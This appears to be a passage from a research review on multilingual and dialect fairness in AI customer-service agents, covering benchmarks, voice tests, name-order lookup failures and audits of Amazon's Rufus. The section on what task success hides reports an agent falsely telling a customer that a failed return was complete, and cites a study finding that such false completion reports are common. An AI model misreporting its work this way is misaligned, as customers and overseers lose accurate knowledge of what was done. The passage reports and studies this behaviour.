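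GPT-5 scored between 0.87 and 0.93 in all six languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.85 in English but only 0.48 in Italian, while Qwen3-32B scored 0.40 in English and 0.51 to 0.56 in the other languages. All these models are now more than a year old. These scores are not comparable with the pass^3 scores from τ-bench, because Almeida and colleagues use the same name for a different calculation. They cube the share of successful runs, so a request that succeeds in two of three runs earns (2/3)³, or about 0.30, whereas it would earn 0 under the formula of Yao and colleagues.

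For languages with less training text, the best evidence comes from *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which has 699 tasks in 23 languages. It tested five leading models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Success rates were 5.7 to 9.5 points lower in eight languages with little training text, such as Tamil, Telugu and Khmer, than in seven with a lot, such as English, Chinese and Arabic. These averages combine customer service with travel planning and other office work, so they don't measure performance on refund requests alone.

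Language can cause trouble outside the model, as in the shopping task. The agent has to fill a cart with products that meet the customer's conditions, and it finds them with a search tool that ranks products by how many words they share with the query. In English, the models made 4.5 to 6.3 searches per run, and 6% to 17% returned nothing. In the eight languages with little training text, they made 10 to 30 searches per run, and 54% to 69% returned nothing.

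Agents often found the right products in the end. In one Telugu run, Qwen-3.8-Max began by searching the Telugu catalogue with English phrases. It eventually found what it needed using Telugu phrases, but 126 of its 158 searches returned nothing. It took 201 tool calls to find the same four products it had found with 25 in the English run. Claude Opus 4.8 had similar trouble finding a parka in Belarusian and needed 90 searches for a task that took four in English.

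All four runs count as equally successful. But the customers who wrote in Telugu and Belarusian would probably have waited much longer, and a company that limits the number of steps per case might have ended their cases before the agent found anything. A search tool that handles different wordings better could help these customers even if the model stayed the same.

Conversations in languages with little training text still cost more than English ones when they go equally smoothly. Kuang and colleagues compared customer-service runs that succeeded in both English and one of these languages, with the same number of messages and tool calls. The models processed 1.6 to 3.2 times as many input tokens, the pieces of text that companies pay for, in the other language as in English. The Japanese results suggest that using a smaller model for these languages to save money would be a bad idea.

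### Phone calls in six languages

On the phone, an agent also has to recognize spoken names correctly and respond at the right time. In *τ-Multilingual*, Ray, Paiva and colleagues (2026) extended a voice version of τ-bench from English to Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Korean and Mandarin. They ran 50 tasks from each of three businesses in all six languages with five versions of the agent, for a total of 4,500 calls. Two versions used a GPT voice model, two used Gemini and one used Grok. A language model wrote the caller's words and a speech generator read them aloud. The callers had local names and habits of speech, and native speakers reviewed the voices and sample calls.

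Success rates in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi were within 3.2 percentage points of the rate in English. The rate was 14.7 points lower in Korean and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin. These figures average all five agents, with one call per task. For the confirmatory test of whether the losses could be due to chance, Ray and colleagues used only the four GPT and Gemini versions and gave each a second call per task. The estimated losses in this test were larger, at 18.8 points for Korean (95% confidence interval 14.8 to 23.3) and 9.5 for Mandarin (6.0 to 13.4). Success rates in the other three languages did not differ significantly from the rate in English.

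The estimates differ mainly because the confirmatory test leaves out Grok, whose success rate varied least between languages. If the second round of calls went like the first, the two Korean figures imply that Grok did about as well in Korean as in English. The larger estimates are therefore more precise for GPT and Gemini, but they don't apply to every voice agent. Grok had the highest overall success rate, at 75.1%. However, its calls averaged 24.7 minutes, versus 12 to 14 for the others, and its speech had the most errors.

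Korean itself doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Two text agents completed 82.0% of the Korean tasks, while the voice agents completed 40.9% of the same tasks. The text agents used different models from the voice agents, so speech may not explain the whole gap, but the gap was much smaller in Spanish, at 16.8 points. In 46.3% of Korean calls, the agent failed to respond in time or to stop talking when the caller spoke, compared with 27.8% of English calls. Agents talked over the caller in 90.9% of Mandarin calls, compared with 78.0% of English calls. However, the identity check at the start of the call reduced success the most.

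### A family name in the wrong field

Yano and colleagues print a written conversation from their Japanese shop in which this check goes wrong. The agent, a small Qwen3.5 model, asks the customer for either an email address or a name and postcode. The customer can't remember the email address and gives the name Sasaki Haruka and the postcode 275-9092. Sasaki is the family name, which comes first in Japanese, as it does in Korean and Mandarin.

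The agent's lookup tool has separate fields for first and last names. The agent fills them in the order it received the words, so it searches for a customer with the first name Sasaki and the last name Haruka. The database has the names the other way around, and the tool accepts only an exact match, so it reports that no such customer exists.

Without a confirmed identity, the agent can't open the order, so it never checks whether the purchase is within the return period or applies the refund policy. The customer gave a correct name and postcode and may be entitled to a refund, but the agent never decides the case.

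Ray and colleagues found the same mistake in the voice tests, and they attribute much of the drop in performance in Korean and Mandarin to failed identity checks. The GPT and Gemini agents found the exact customer record in 81–85% of English calls, 60–74% of Mandarin calls and 26–56% of Korean calls, although the callers had given their names correctly. In Mandarin, the lookup could fail even when the caller spelled the name in Latin letters exactly as it appeared in the database, because the agent reversed the name order. Some callers also explained which Chinese characters they used, which made the lookup harder because the records held only Latin letters.

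Differences in lookup success don't fully explain the differences in task success. In Korean, the lookup succeeded at least 25 points less often than in English, yet task success was only 18.8 points lower. Some callers who failed the check would presumably have failed later anyway, and in other calls the agent may have found another way to identify the caller. Letting callers identify themselves by phone number had no consistent advantage. At the phone company, success was slightly higher with a phone number than with name and date of birth in Korean (35.2% versus 32.0%) but lower in Mandarin (33.6% versus 40.8%), though the two methods were used for different tasks.

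Changing the script of names in the records also gave mixed results. Ray and colleagues repeated 30 shop tasks in Hindi and Mandarin, with one call per task. When they stored Mandarin names in Chinese characters instead of Latin letters, the GPT agent's success rate rose from 36.7% to 53.3%, while Gemini's stayed at 53.3%. When they stored Hindi names in Devanagari, GPT's success rate fell from 63.3% to 36.7%. With so few calls, these differences could partly be luck, but they don't support storing every name in its original script.

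A more direct remedy would be a lookup tool that tries both name orders before it reports a failure. Stronger agents can also recover by themselves. In a Japanese test where the records held only Latin letters, GLM-5.2 searched for a customer's name in Japanese script and found nothing. It then asked the customer to confirm the spelling and searched again in Latin letters, which worked.

A fairness audit can easily miss these failures. If a company compares only the refunds its agent granted and refused, Korean and English speakers may appear to be treated the same, because callers who failed the identity check have no recorded decision. The audit needs to include everyone who made a request.

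### What task success hides

A failed run can harm the customer, the company or both. Telling Mei Davis that the water bottle couldn't be returned would be a wrongful refusal. In one of the Japanese airline tests, a customer falsely claimed that the airline had cancelled a flight. The agent, a very small Gemma model, didn't check the claim and issued a travel voucher for 15,000 yen, which is a wrongful grant. In another of these tests, a customer named Suzuki wanted to cancel two bookings and upgrade a third. The agent correctly worked out that the policy forbade the cancellations and allowed the upgrade, but it passed the case to a human without making the upgrade. Leaving the task unfinished also counts as a failure.

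The final database doesn't always show which outcome occurred. If Davis's bottle is still marked as delivered, the agent may have refused the return, escalated the case or never found the order. An unfinished conversation can also count as a success. Some tasks test whether an agent refuses a forbidden request, and their answer keys require the database to stay unchanged. Under the original scoring rule, an agent that fails to identify the customer passes such a task unless the key also requires certain information in the agent's messages. Failed identity checks in Korean could therefore raise an agent's score on those tasks and lower it on the others.

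The customer may not know that anything went wrong until an expected refund fails to arrive. In one Japanese conversation, an agent tried to return a keyboard and a mouse. The keyboard return failed with an error, but the agent told the customer that both returns were complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, in a test with personal apps, such false reports made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished.

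As with accuracy, success rates can be equal in two languages even when different cases succeed. In the Southeast Asian tests, average success was 0.62 in English and 0.61 when only the conversation was in another language. The results could differ on as few as 1% of the tasks, or on as many as 77% if none of the 38% that failed in English were among the 39% that failed in the other language. Part of the difference would come from random variation between repeated runs.

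Another measure from the same study shows that some failures do depend on the task. The agents solved 109 of the 114 shop tasks in at least one of nine runs in English, and 94 in Indonesian. At least 15 tasks were therefore solved in English but failed in all nine Indonesian runs. The cause could be the agents, the simulated customer or the translation.

A search found no benchmark that reports wrongful refusals, wrongful grants and unfinished cases separately for each language. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) focuses on customer complaints, but its conversations are mainly in English. Ticket-Bench comes closer than most because 15% of its requests have no ticket that meets the conditions, so any purchase in those cases is a mistake at the customer's expense. Almeida and colleagues include these requests in the overall score, so it isn't clear whether agents buy unwanted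 tickets more often in some languages.

*OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual test of general assistant tasks, offers the nearest hint. Outside English, all three agents it examined closely spent a larger share of their tool calls on lookups and a smaller share on changing records. Similarly, in BabelArena, failed runs in Thai and Tamil involved tool problems or loops without progress more often than failed runs in English and Chinese did. These results suggest that customers who write in other languages may more often get nothing done than have a request wrongly granted.

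But the share of tool calls that make changes can fall even if the number of changes stays the same. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, the number of tool calls rose by as much as 41% in Hindi. If an agent makes 41% more calls but the same number of changes, the share falls by 29%. Researchers could settle the question by using the logs of existing tests to count, for each language, the required changes that agents failed to make and the forbidden changes that they made. They would still have to read the conversations to tell a refusal from an unfinished case.

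## Whether agents take the same steps in every language

An agent can end with the same correct records in two languages but take very different steps to get there. One agent needed about eight times as many tool calls to fill a shopping cart in Telugu as in English. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that these differences matter to a company even when the outcome is right, because extra steps add cost and delay, and a step taken only in Hindi can cause errors that English tests miss. *Lost in Execution* (2026) documents a related error in which the agent picks the right tool but enters a value in Chinese, Hindi or Igbo, and the software can't run the call because it requires English.

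Companies also write safeguards for a particular sequence of actions. For example, if a company sets its tool-call limit using English refunds, an agent that also translates messages in Hindi cases will reach the limit more often and escalate more of those cases, even though nothing is wrong with the requests.

Overall success rates can hide differences in how agents behave across languages. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) changed the language of the simulated customer in τ-bench and found no clear change in success rates, but one agent's breakdown rate changed by a factor of two to ten. The effect reversed in a second set of tasks, so it doesn't show that one language is generally harder.

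### Measuring how similar two runs are

Mukherjee and colleagues collected 2.38 million runs from eight models in 41 languages. The models could choose among five tools (Search, Calc, Translate, Summarize and Finish) and had to write each step in a fixed format. The team then compared the sequences of tool names. The similarity of two sequences A and B is

S = 2M / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of steps and M is the number of steps that match in order. If an agent uses Search, Calc and Finish in English, and Translate, Search, Calc and Finish in Hindi, three steps match and the similarity is 6/7, or about 0.86.

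To allow for repeat noise, the team ran the tasks twice in each language. Retention compares the two kinds of agreement:

retention = similarity across languages / similarity between two runs in one language

For Qwen3-235B at temperature zero, the average similarity is 0.6787 between two runs in the same language and 0.4902 between two runs in different languages. The second figure is 72% of the first, a ratio called retention. The paper reports 73% because it averages over pairs of runs rather than over benchmarks. By the paper's method, retention was between 71% and 73% for all four larger models (Qwen3-235B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-4-Maverick and Sarvam-M), although they differ widely in size and training.

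Retention was higher at a temperature of 0.5, at 79% to 92%, but only because the models were less consistent within a language, where similarity fell from 0.84 to 0.70. Average similarity across languages was almost the same at both temperatures, at 0.60 and 0.61. Random sampling therefore doesn't explain why the steps differ between languages, and a retention figure is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

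### Five sources of error

Simply averaging the similarity between languages would be misleading for five reasons:

- Without a second run in the same language, repeat noise looks like an effect of language.
- Short runs tend to look more alike. Two runs that share only the final Finish have a similarity of 0.5 if each has two steps, but 0.1 if each has ten. The team therefore adjusted its comparisons so that both sides had the same mix of lengths.
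- Two runs with no readable steps count as identical, so a model that never uses a tool appears perfectly consistent. The team dropped every pair that included an empty run.
- A model that seldom repeats its own steps has little agreement to lose when the language changes. Retention corrects for this by dividing by the agreement within a language. Without that correction, ranking the four larger models by how much agreement they lose gives nearly opposite orders at the two temperatures.
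- Runs on unrelated tasks already share many steps. The team measured this by shuffling which run belonged to which task, and found an average similarity of about 0.56.

The last correction changes the result most. For Qwen3-235B, runs on different tasks have a similarity of 0.450. Subtracting this from both figures gives (0.4902 − 0.450) / (0.6787 − 0.450), or about 18%. For the four larger models, retention falls from 71–73% to 15–18%.

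Runs on different tasks often match because the model follows a routine, such as translating, searching and finishing. The higher figure includes that routine, so it is more relevant to a company that wants to know whether a safeguard built around the routine will work in Hindi. The lower figure measures how much of the model's adaptation to a particular task stays the same when the language changes.

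Correcting for chance also reverses the order of two smaller models. Before the correction, Qwen3-8B retained 80% and Gemma-3-4B 63%, but Qwen3-8B's runs were so short that even runs on different tasks had a similarity of 0.67. After the correction, Gemma-3-4B retained 15.5% and Qwen3-8B 10.9%.

The narrow range of 71–73% probably also depends on the instructions. When the team asked for at least eight steps instead of at most two, Qwen3-235B's retention fell from 81% to 74%, while Gemma-3-27B's rose from 77% to 81%. Both changes are larger than the differences among the four models.

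### Working through English

Mukherjee and colleagues think the steps differ mainly because agents translate a request into English and then plan in English. Kuang and colleagues examined 2,000 runs in which an agent with working tools had switched out of the customer's language, and 91.2% of the switches were to English. A typical switch was a remark such as "Let me check the weather now" before a tool call.

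To test the explanation, Mukherjee and colleagues removed the translation tool in one experiment and, in another, required models to use it first. The table shows the number of benchmarks, out of six, on which each change had the predicted effect after the adjustment for length.

| Model | Non-English runs that normally began with Translate | Removing the tool lowered agreement across languages | Requiring it raised agreement |
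|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M | 43% | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70% | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 81% | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84% | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Removing the tool affected the models that relied on it most. Requiring it helped most often where the models had used it least. The team tested Gemma and Qwen first, then wrote down its predictions for the other two models before running them. Removing the tool made all four models' runs shorter, so without the adjustment for length, it would have seemed to raise agreement in all of them.

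This is reasonable evidence that translation affects the steps agents take, but the models with more room to increase their use of translation didn't always gain more agreement. Sarvam-M had the most room, yet gained much less than Gemma. When Qwen and Llama lost the translation tool, they mostly used Summarize instead. Summarize also gave them text in English, so removing the translation tool didn't fully stop them from working through English.

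The experiment's setup also encouraged the models to use English. The instructions were in English and told the models they had to use tools, and the translation tool provided could translate only into English. A service agent without such a tool might take more similar steps in every language.

The team also told two models to reason in the language of the task. On tasks in non-Latin scripts, Gemma reasoned in that language in 0.79% of runs and Sarvam-M in 0.08%. Because the models almost never followed the instruction, the experiment can't show whether reasoning in the customer's language would have changed their steps.

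Other ways of changing the reasoning language may work better. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), researchers started a specially trained model's answers to maths problems with a short phrase in the user's language, such as "D'accord" in French. The model then always reasoned in that language, except when the language was Swahili. But *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, describes models switching back to English.

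When a model does switch the language it reasons in, its decisions can change. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a country in a strategy game. The country was already winning and could launch a nuclear strike without retaliation. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of 30 runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched in 80%, and chance could explain the difference from 93%.

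Telling the model to reason in English also more than doubled the launch rate, which was 40% with an English prompt and no instruction about the reasoning language. An auditor who adds such an instruction may therefore be testing an agent that behaves differently from the one customers use. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is unusual because of the country's history, so the reasoning language may affect refund decisions much less.

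### A parsing rule that hid correct answers

In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, the software that extracted the steps searched for lines in the required format, such as "Action: Translate(...)". GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "We will use Translate" instead, so the software found no steps in 76% of the model's runs and scored its accuracy below 2%. Before the corrections, it also had the two highest scores for agreement across languages, because two runs with no extracted steps counted as identical.

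The team then added two worked examples of the format to the prompt. Measured accuracy rose from 1.7% to 44.2%, but accuracy among the answers the software could read fell slightly, from 81% to 76%, so the model had mainly learned to write in a readable format. If a model breaks the format more often in some languages, the same parsing rule can make it look worse at those languages than it is.

But some empty runs are real failures. Qwen3-235B made no tool call on about a fifth of the longest tasks, and the same tasks failed in the same languages when the team repeated them. Many of these failures were in Indian languages with little training text. A company therefore needs to read a sample of empty runs before deciding whether to fix the parser or the agent.

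### Details lost between the request and the plan

In some systems, a planner agent splits the request into smaller tasks and other agents carry them out. If the planner misinterprets the request, the other agents can follow the plan perfectly and still give the wrong answer. *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (Pahuja, Brokman and colleagues, 2026) examines 80 research tasks that a system had solved in English but failed in another language.

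The researchers found that plans lost or changed five kinds of detail: the people or things in question, the source to use, the dates, the operations to perform and the form of the answer. In later tests, one Yoruba request was for the main course that was on a Chicago restaurant's menu on March 22, 2021, but not on April 21. The plan used April 20 instead, and the system returned six dishes, none of them the correct answer, shrimp. In a refund case, a similar mistake could put a purchase outside the return period.

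A plan can keep the details of a request but get the steps wrong. For example, one request in Kyrgyz was to find who was prime minister, in April 1977, of the first place named in the Book of Esther. The planner searched the Book of Esther for a prime minister. It should have identified the place as India and then looked up India's prime minister at that time, Morarji Desai.

Errors in the operations were the most common of the five kinds, making up 24% to 37% of failures, depending on the model. In Kyrgyz, Yoruba and Igbo, they accounted for most failures in two of the three models tested. A judge model classified the failures. People who checked 122 of the classifications mostly agreed, but all 122 came from the same model.

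As a remedy, Pahuja and colleagues have a model fill in a short form in English, called TART, before planning starts. The form lists the request's entities, dates, sources, attachment type, operations and answer type. The planner and the other agents receive it along with the original request. With GPT-5-mini, the form raised average accuracy across eleven languages from 24.9% to 30.5%, a gain of 5.6 percentage points. A second run showed a gain of 4.7 points.

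The form improved accuracy more than it narrowed the gap between English and the other languages. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy in the other ten languages rose by 5.7 points on average in the first run, compared with 4.9 in English. With Mistral-Large-3, accuracy rose by 9.7 points in English but only 5.4 in the other six languages tested, which widened the gap. On the hardest tasks, which need about 13 steps, the form did not improve average accuracy across the three models.

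A refund agent could fill in a similar form with the order number, the purchase date, the fault and what the customer wants. Even if this didn't improve its decisions, the completed forms would help an auditor. If the Tamil and English versions of a matched case produced forms with different purchase dates, the auditor would know that the error arose before the agent applied the policy.

### From steps to decisions

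The tools in Mukherjee and colleagues' study returned no results, so a model couldn't discover a mistake and change course. Most tasks came from language benchmarks, such as reading comprehension tests, and many didn't need tools. An agent handling a refund has less freedom in choosing its steps, because it usually has to find the order first. The tasks closest to customer service were 100 invented planning problems, some about exceptions to policies, and average retention on them was 69%.

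In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, the agents did run the tools, and their steps still differed between languages. GPT-5.4 made 21.6% more tool calls on average in other languages than in English, while Claude Opus 4.7 made 7.6% fewer. The extra calls don't explain GPT-5.4's lower success, since they increased at least as much on tasks where its accuracy didn't fall. Claude made fewer calls on the tasks where it did worse, which suggests it stopped too early. Some of these differences are probably random variation between repeated runs.

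Much of the rise in failures outside English came from agents taking the wrong number of actions. But the scoring also counted some runs as failures when the agent made a harmless mistake, corrected it and left everything as it should be. In a refund case, such a run would still have given the customer the right decision.

Taking similar steps across languages also doesn't reliably indicate accuracy. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, agreement across languages and accuracy were only moderately correlated (about 0.38), and the correlation was negative in 5 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On one test of cause and effect, Qwen3-235B's accuracy ranged from 99% in its best language to 33% in its worst.

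Mukherjee and colleagues compared only the names of the tools, so steps they counted as identical can still lead to different decisions. An agent that refunds $54 in English and $20 in Tamil could use the same sequence of tools. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that when six models repeated identical tasks, they were less consistent in the values they entered (0.69) than in the sequence of tools they used (0.87). An auditor who compares logs therefore has to check the amounts as well as the steps.

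## Tests with real people and deployed products

In τ-bench and most of the benchmarks built on it, a language model plays the customer. Few researchers have checked whether agents serve real people equally well, and the closest test covers only English. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks. The researchers measured task success, not how often the agent granted or refused a request.

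### Shoppers in four countries

The agent ran on GPT-4o. To choose tasks of varying difficulty, the team first ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. Each participant did two tasks from the harder half and two from the easier half. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, hear all the options and take the most expensive. Participants had to follow the instructions but otherwise wrote as they normally would.

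Each group had about 40 people, except that the team could recruit only 22 speakers of African American English aged 55 and over. The table's last column shows how badly simulated customers predicted each group's results.

| Group | Age | Task success | Prediction error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
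| Standard American English | 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| African American English | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| African American English | 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English. The difference was also significant in a regression that accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, with the odds of success about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English.

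The gap grows from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among those 55 and over, but the speakers of African American English in the older group had only about 88 conversations in total. A rough calculation that treats every conversation as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 31 points for the older group's gap. By the same method, chance could explain the difference between the two age groups. The estimate of the overall gap, 11 points, is more precise, with an interval of about 5 to 18.

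Young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates 3 to 6 points below those of young speakers of Standard American English, but none of these differences was statistically significant. With about 40 people in each group, a difference between two groups would have to be roughly 11 points to be significant. The study therefore can't rule out that the agent served customers in some countries noticeably worse.

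### How far simulated customers were off

The team chose tasks on which this agent averages a 50% success rate with simulated customers, so a company that had tested it only that way would have expected 50% for everyone. The actual rate was almost exactly 50% for speakers of Standard American English, but 11 points below that for speakers of African American English.

The good match for the first group is partly luck, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Simulated customers never succeeded on the hardest tasks, but Americans of both dialects together succeeded on 30.8% of them. On tasks where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time, people managed only 39.0%. To keep such errors from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues compare the results at each level of difficulty:

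prediction error = Σᵢ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English.

Some of this error comes from how the team sorted the tasks. A task that the agent solves a fifth of the time has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the agent can probably solve some of the tasks labelled 0%. People would then do better than predicted on the "hardest" tasks even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones. But every group did the same tasks, so this can't explain why the error is so much larger for one dialect. Chance also adds roughly 5 points to the error for a group of 40, which makes the ranking of India, Kenya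 and Nigeria unreliable.

Adjusting the simulated customer made it more accurate for some groups and less accurate for others. The simulated customer used polite phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of its messages, about twice as often as people did. When the team told it to be less polite, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. When the team gave it a typical name and home city, the error fell by 7.9 points for India but rose by 8.6 for Kenya. Even with these details, the agent succeeded on 55.6% of tasks for simulated Indian customers, compared with 46.2% for real ones.

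Which model plays the customer matters about as much. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two languages could therefore differ by several percentage points on a benchmark because the simulated customer plays its part better in one of them, as happened in the Japanese shop.

### Possible causes of the dialect gap

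The agent may have misread African American English, or the participants may have passed on their instructions differently. The study can't separate these two explanations.

Details seem to have been lost somewhere between the instructions and the agent's actions. For speakers of African American English, the agent took the right action with the wrong details on 39.0% of tasks, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. The rates of other errors differed by less than 5 points between the groups. In one task, for example, the customer wants to upgrade every item to the most expensive version but keep the same shoe size. If the agent orders the wrong size, it may have misunderstood the customer's message, or the customer may never have mentioned the size.

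Participants often left out details or misunderstood things. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and blamed the customer in 62% of them, the agent in 24% and both in 11%. They report these shares for all human customers together, so it isn't known whether speakers of African American English left out more details or whether the agent misread them more often. Counting the missing details by dialect in the existing transcripts could largely settle this.

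The instructions were in standard English and sometimes very complicated. One customer has $1,131 left on a card and an order worth more than $1,160. They first ask to split the payment, then to cancel the most expensive item, then to switch everything to the cheapest options, and finally to cancel the order, making each new request only if the previous one is impossible. Real customers know what they want and don't have to memorise a script, so a gap caused by following instructions might be smaller in real service.

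Race and dialect also can't be separated in this study, because the team kept only White participants who described their everyday English as mostly standard and Black participants who described theirs as mostly African American English. Without Black speakers of Standard American English, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from dialect and how much from other differences between the groups, such as income or where people live. The team replaced every name with a code like "b63", so any prejudice would have had to be a reaction to the text, not to a name.

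The dialect label also doesn't show how people wrote. Somebody who speaks African American English at home may write to a shop in standard English. The two groups' messages averaged 12.4 and 12.6 words and contained polite phrases about equally often, so brevity and rudeness are unlikely explanations. Researchers could test the effect of wording by rewriting each participant's messages in the other dialect and comparing the responses to the two versions.

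The agent is also an old one, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Seshadri and colleagues chose it because it came out before τ-bench, so its training data couldn't have included the tasks. Agents from 2026 solve far more of these tasks with simulated customers and would probably misread fewer messages. A stronger model still wouldn't have details the customer left out, such as a shoe size, although it might ask for them.

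Even if the participants caused most of the gap, a company would still have reason to worry about it. An agent that asks "Which size?" before placing an order would help everyone who leaves out details, especially the customers who do so most often.

### Questions without "is"

Harvey and colleagues avoided the problem of instructions in their audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, by writing to it themselves. They started with questions that Amazon had published as examples of what shoppers ask. They kept the standard English version of each question and used the Multi-VALUE program to put it into Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They then used four forms of each version, one unchanged, one in lower case, one without punctuation and one with typing errors. This gave 24 variants of each of 30 questions, or 720 prompts.

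The team typed every question into Rufus in Amazon's mobile app and cleared the chat history after each one. It asked each question only once because Rufus consistently gave the same response to a repeated prompt. It then marked whether each response was wrong and whether it expressed uncertainty, for example by asking for more details. Rufus gave significantly more wrong responses in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard English. Typing errors made the responses worse in every variety. When OLED TVs was misspelled as "Olde TVs", for example, Rufus described them as known for their vintage look.

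Rufus failed far more often on questions about a specific product when they left out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). It failed on 25 of 36 prompts without the verb (69%), compared with 6 of 108 prompts with it (6%). In the failures without the verb, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering. Perhaps it processed the question as a search phrase, since many people would type "jacket machine washable" into a shop's search bar.

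Other features of the dialects don't seem to explain this difference, because the 108 prompts with the verb include Appalachian and Indian English. The pattern is too strong to dismiss, but the 69% rate could be quite different with another set of questions. If each product question appeared in all 24 versions, the 144 prompts come from only six questions.

The audit tests answers about products, and going without an answer about washing a jacket harms a customer less than going without a refund. The prompts also weren't written by people who speak these dialects. Multi-VALUE generated them from standard English prompts, leaving most of the vocabulary unchanged. Many Chicano English prompts came out identical to the standard ones, while some Appalachian prompts were changed so heavily that the team discarded them and generated new ones. Harvey and colleagues therefore treat their results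 as evidence about how Rufus responds to text in these dialects, not about how it treats the people who speak them.

Typing prompts by hand is slow, so the team also built an imitation of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and instructions that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. On more than 90% of prompts, the imitation matched the real product in whether it expressed uncertainty. But it had no product data, so it couldn't reproduce Rufus's wrong answers, which were the more serious problem.

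### From Rufus to Alexa for Shopping

Amazon has changed Rufus since Harvey and colleagues tested it, and renamed it "Alexa for Shopping" on May 13, 2026. The assistant now uses several models, including Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model, and software chooses among them for each question. MediaPost's *Amazon Shifts Strategy, Replaces Rufus With Alexa Shopping Agent* reports that Rufus technology still powers parts of the new assistant, so the weakness found in Rufus may or may not remain.

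Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that shoppers had to click an icon to open Rufus, whereas the new assistant responds in the main search bar by default. More customers will therefore encounter it without looking for it. The software has to classify each entry as a question or a search, which Rufus may have done incorrectly when the verb was missing.

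The assistant can now also explain refund rules, help with returns and cancellations, and connect a customer to a human. Since an update in October 2026, it handles more than 100 kinds of action, including tracking refunds and resolving billing questions, and all US customers can use it. Amazon gives the example "Where is my refund?", which a speaker of African American English might well write as "Where my refund?"

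Amazon's announcements include no results by dialect or language, and a search found no repeat of the audit on the new assistant. One person could rerun the 144 product questions, along with some about returns, in a few days at most.

### Public chatbots in two languages

The most detailed field figures by language come from Canada, where the government is testing AI Answers. This assistant answers questions about federal services, such as work permits and employment insurance, using only government websites. It can explain who is eligible for a benefit, but it doesn't decide applications. In the first trial, in the summer of 2025, experts judged 95% of the English answers and 94% of the French answers accurate (Canada.ca Experience Office, 2025). In the third, which ended in January 2026, the figures were 96.9% for English and 96.1% for French.

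These small gaps are encouraging, but the questions weren't matched, so French speakers may have asked easier ones. The gaps are also imprecise. The third trial's figures come from 1,155 checked answers, 174 of which were graded by software. If a quarter of the answers were in French, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.5 points either way. The first trial's sample size is unclear. The office reports it as 800 questions in one place and as 13% of the total, or about 230, in another.

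The Canada.ca AI Answers team had to work to make French answers as accurate as English ones. In early tests, French answers were more often wrong and more often linked to web addresses that didn't exist, because the model tended to alter an English address slightly or translate it word for word. The team now gives the model French search results and an English translation of the question, has it write the answer in English, and then has it translate that answer into French. *Canada.ca AI Answers wasn't built in a day* (Canada.ca Experience Office, 2026) describes this as much more accurate than working in French throughout.

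One study suggests that the problem is common without such a fix. *Evaluating and mitigating LLM performance disparities on French and English text generation* used 104 questions about safety and regulations in Canada, each in both languages. Human graders found that three models' answers were less accurate in French than in English. Machine translation reduced the difference there too.

The Canadian evidence on other languages is limited. In the first trial, 8.4% of questions were in 19 languages other than English and French, and the assistant answered them less accurately, according to the Canadian Digital Service's *AI Answers* (2025). The team then began translating these questions into English before searching. In the second trial, graders scored 94 answers in 22 languages and found about the same mix of good and bad answers as in English and French. With only about four answers per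 language, the trial could miss poor performance in a single language, such as Punjabi or Tamil.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a chatbot in English and Spanish for people who owe tax or haven't filed a return. An audit by the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that only English speakers could type keywords or questions. TIGTA (2026) recommended adding this feature to the Spanish version and lists the recommendation as open.

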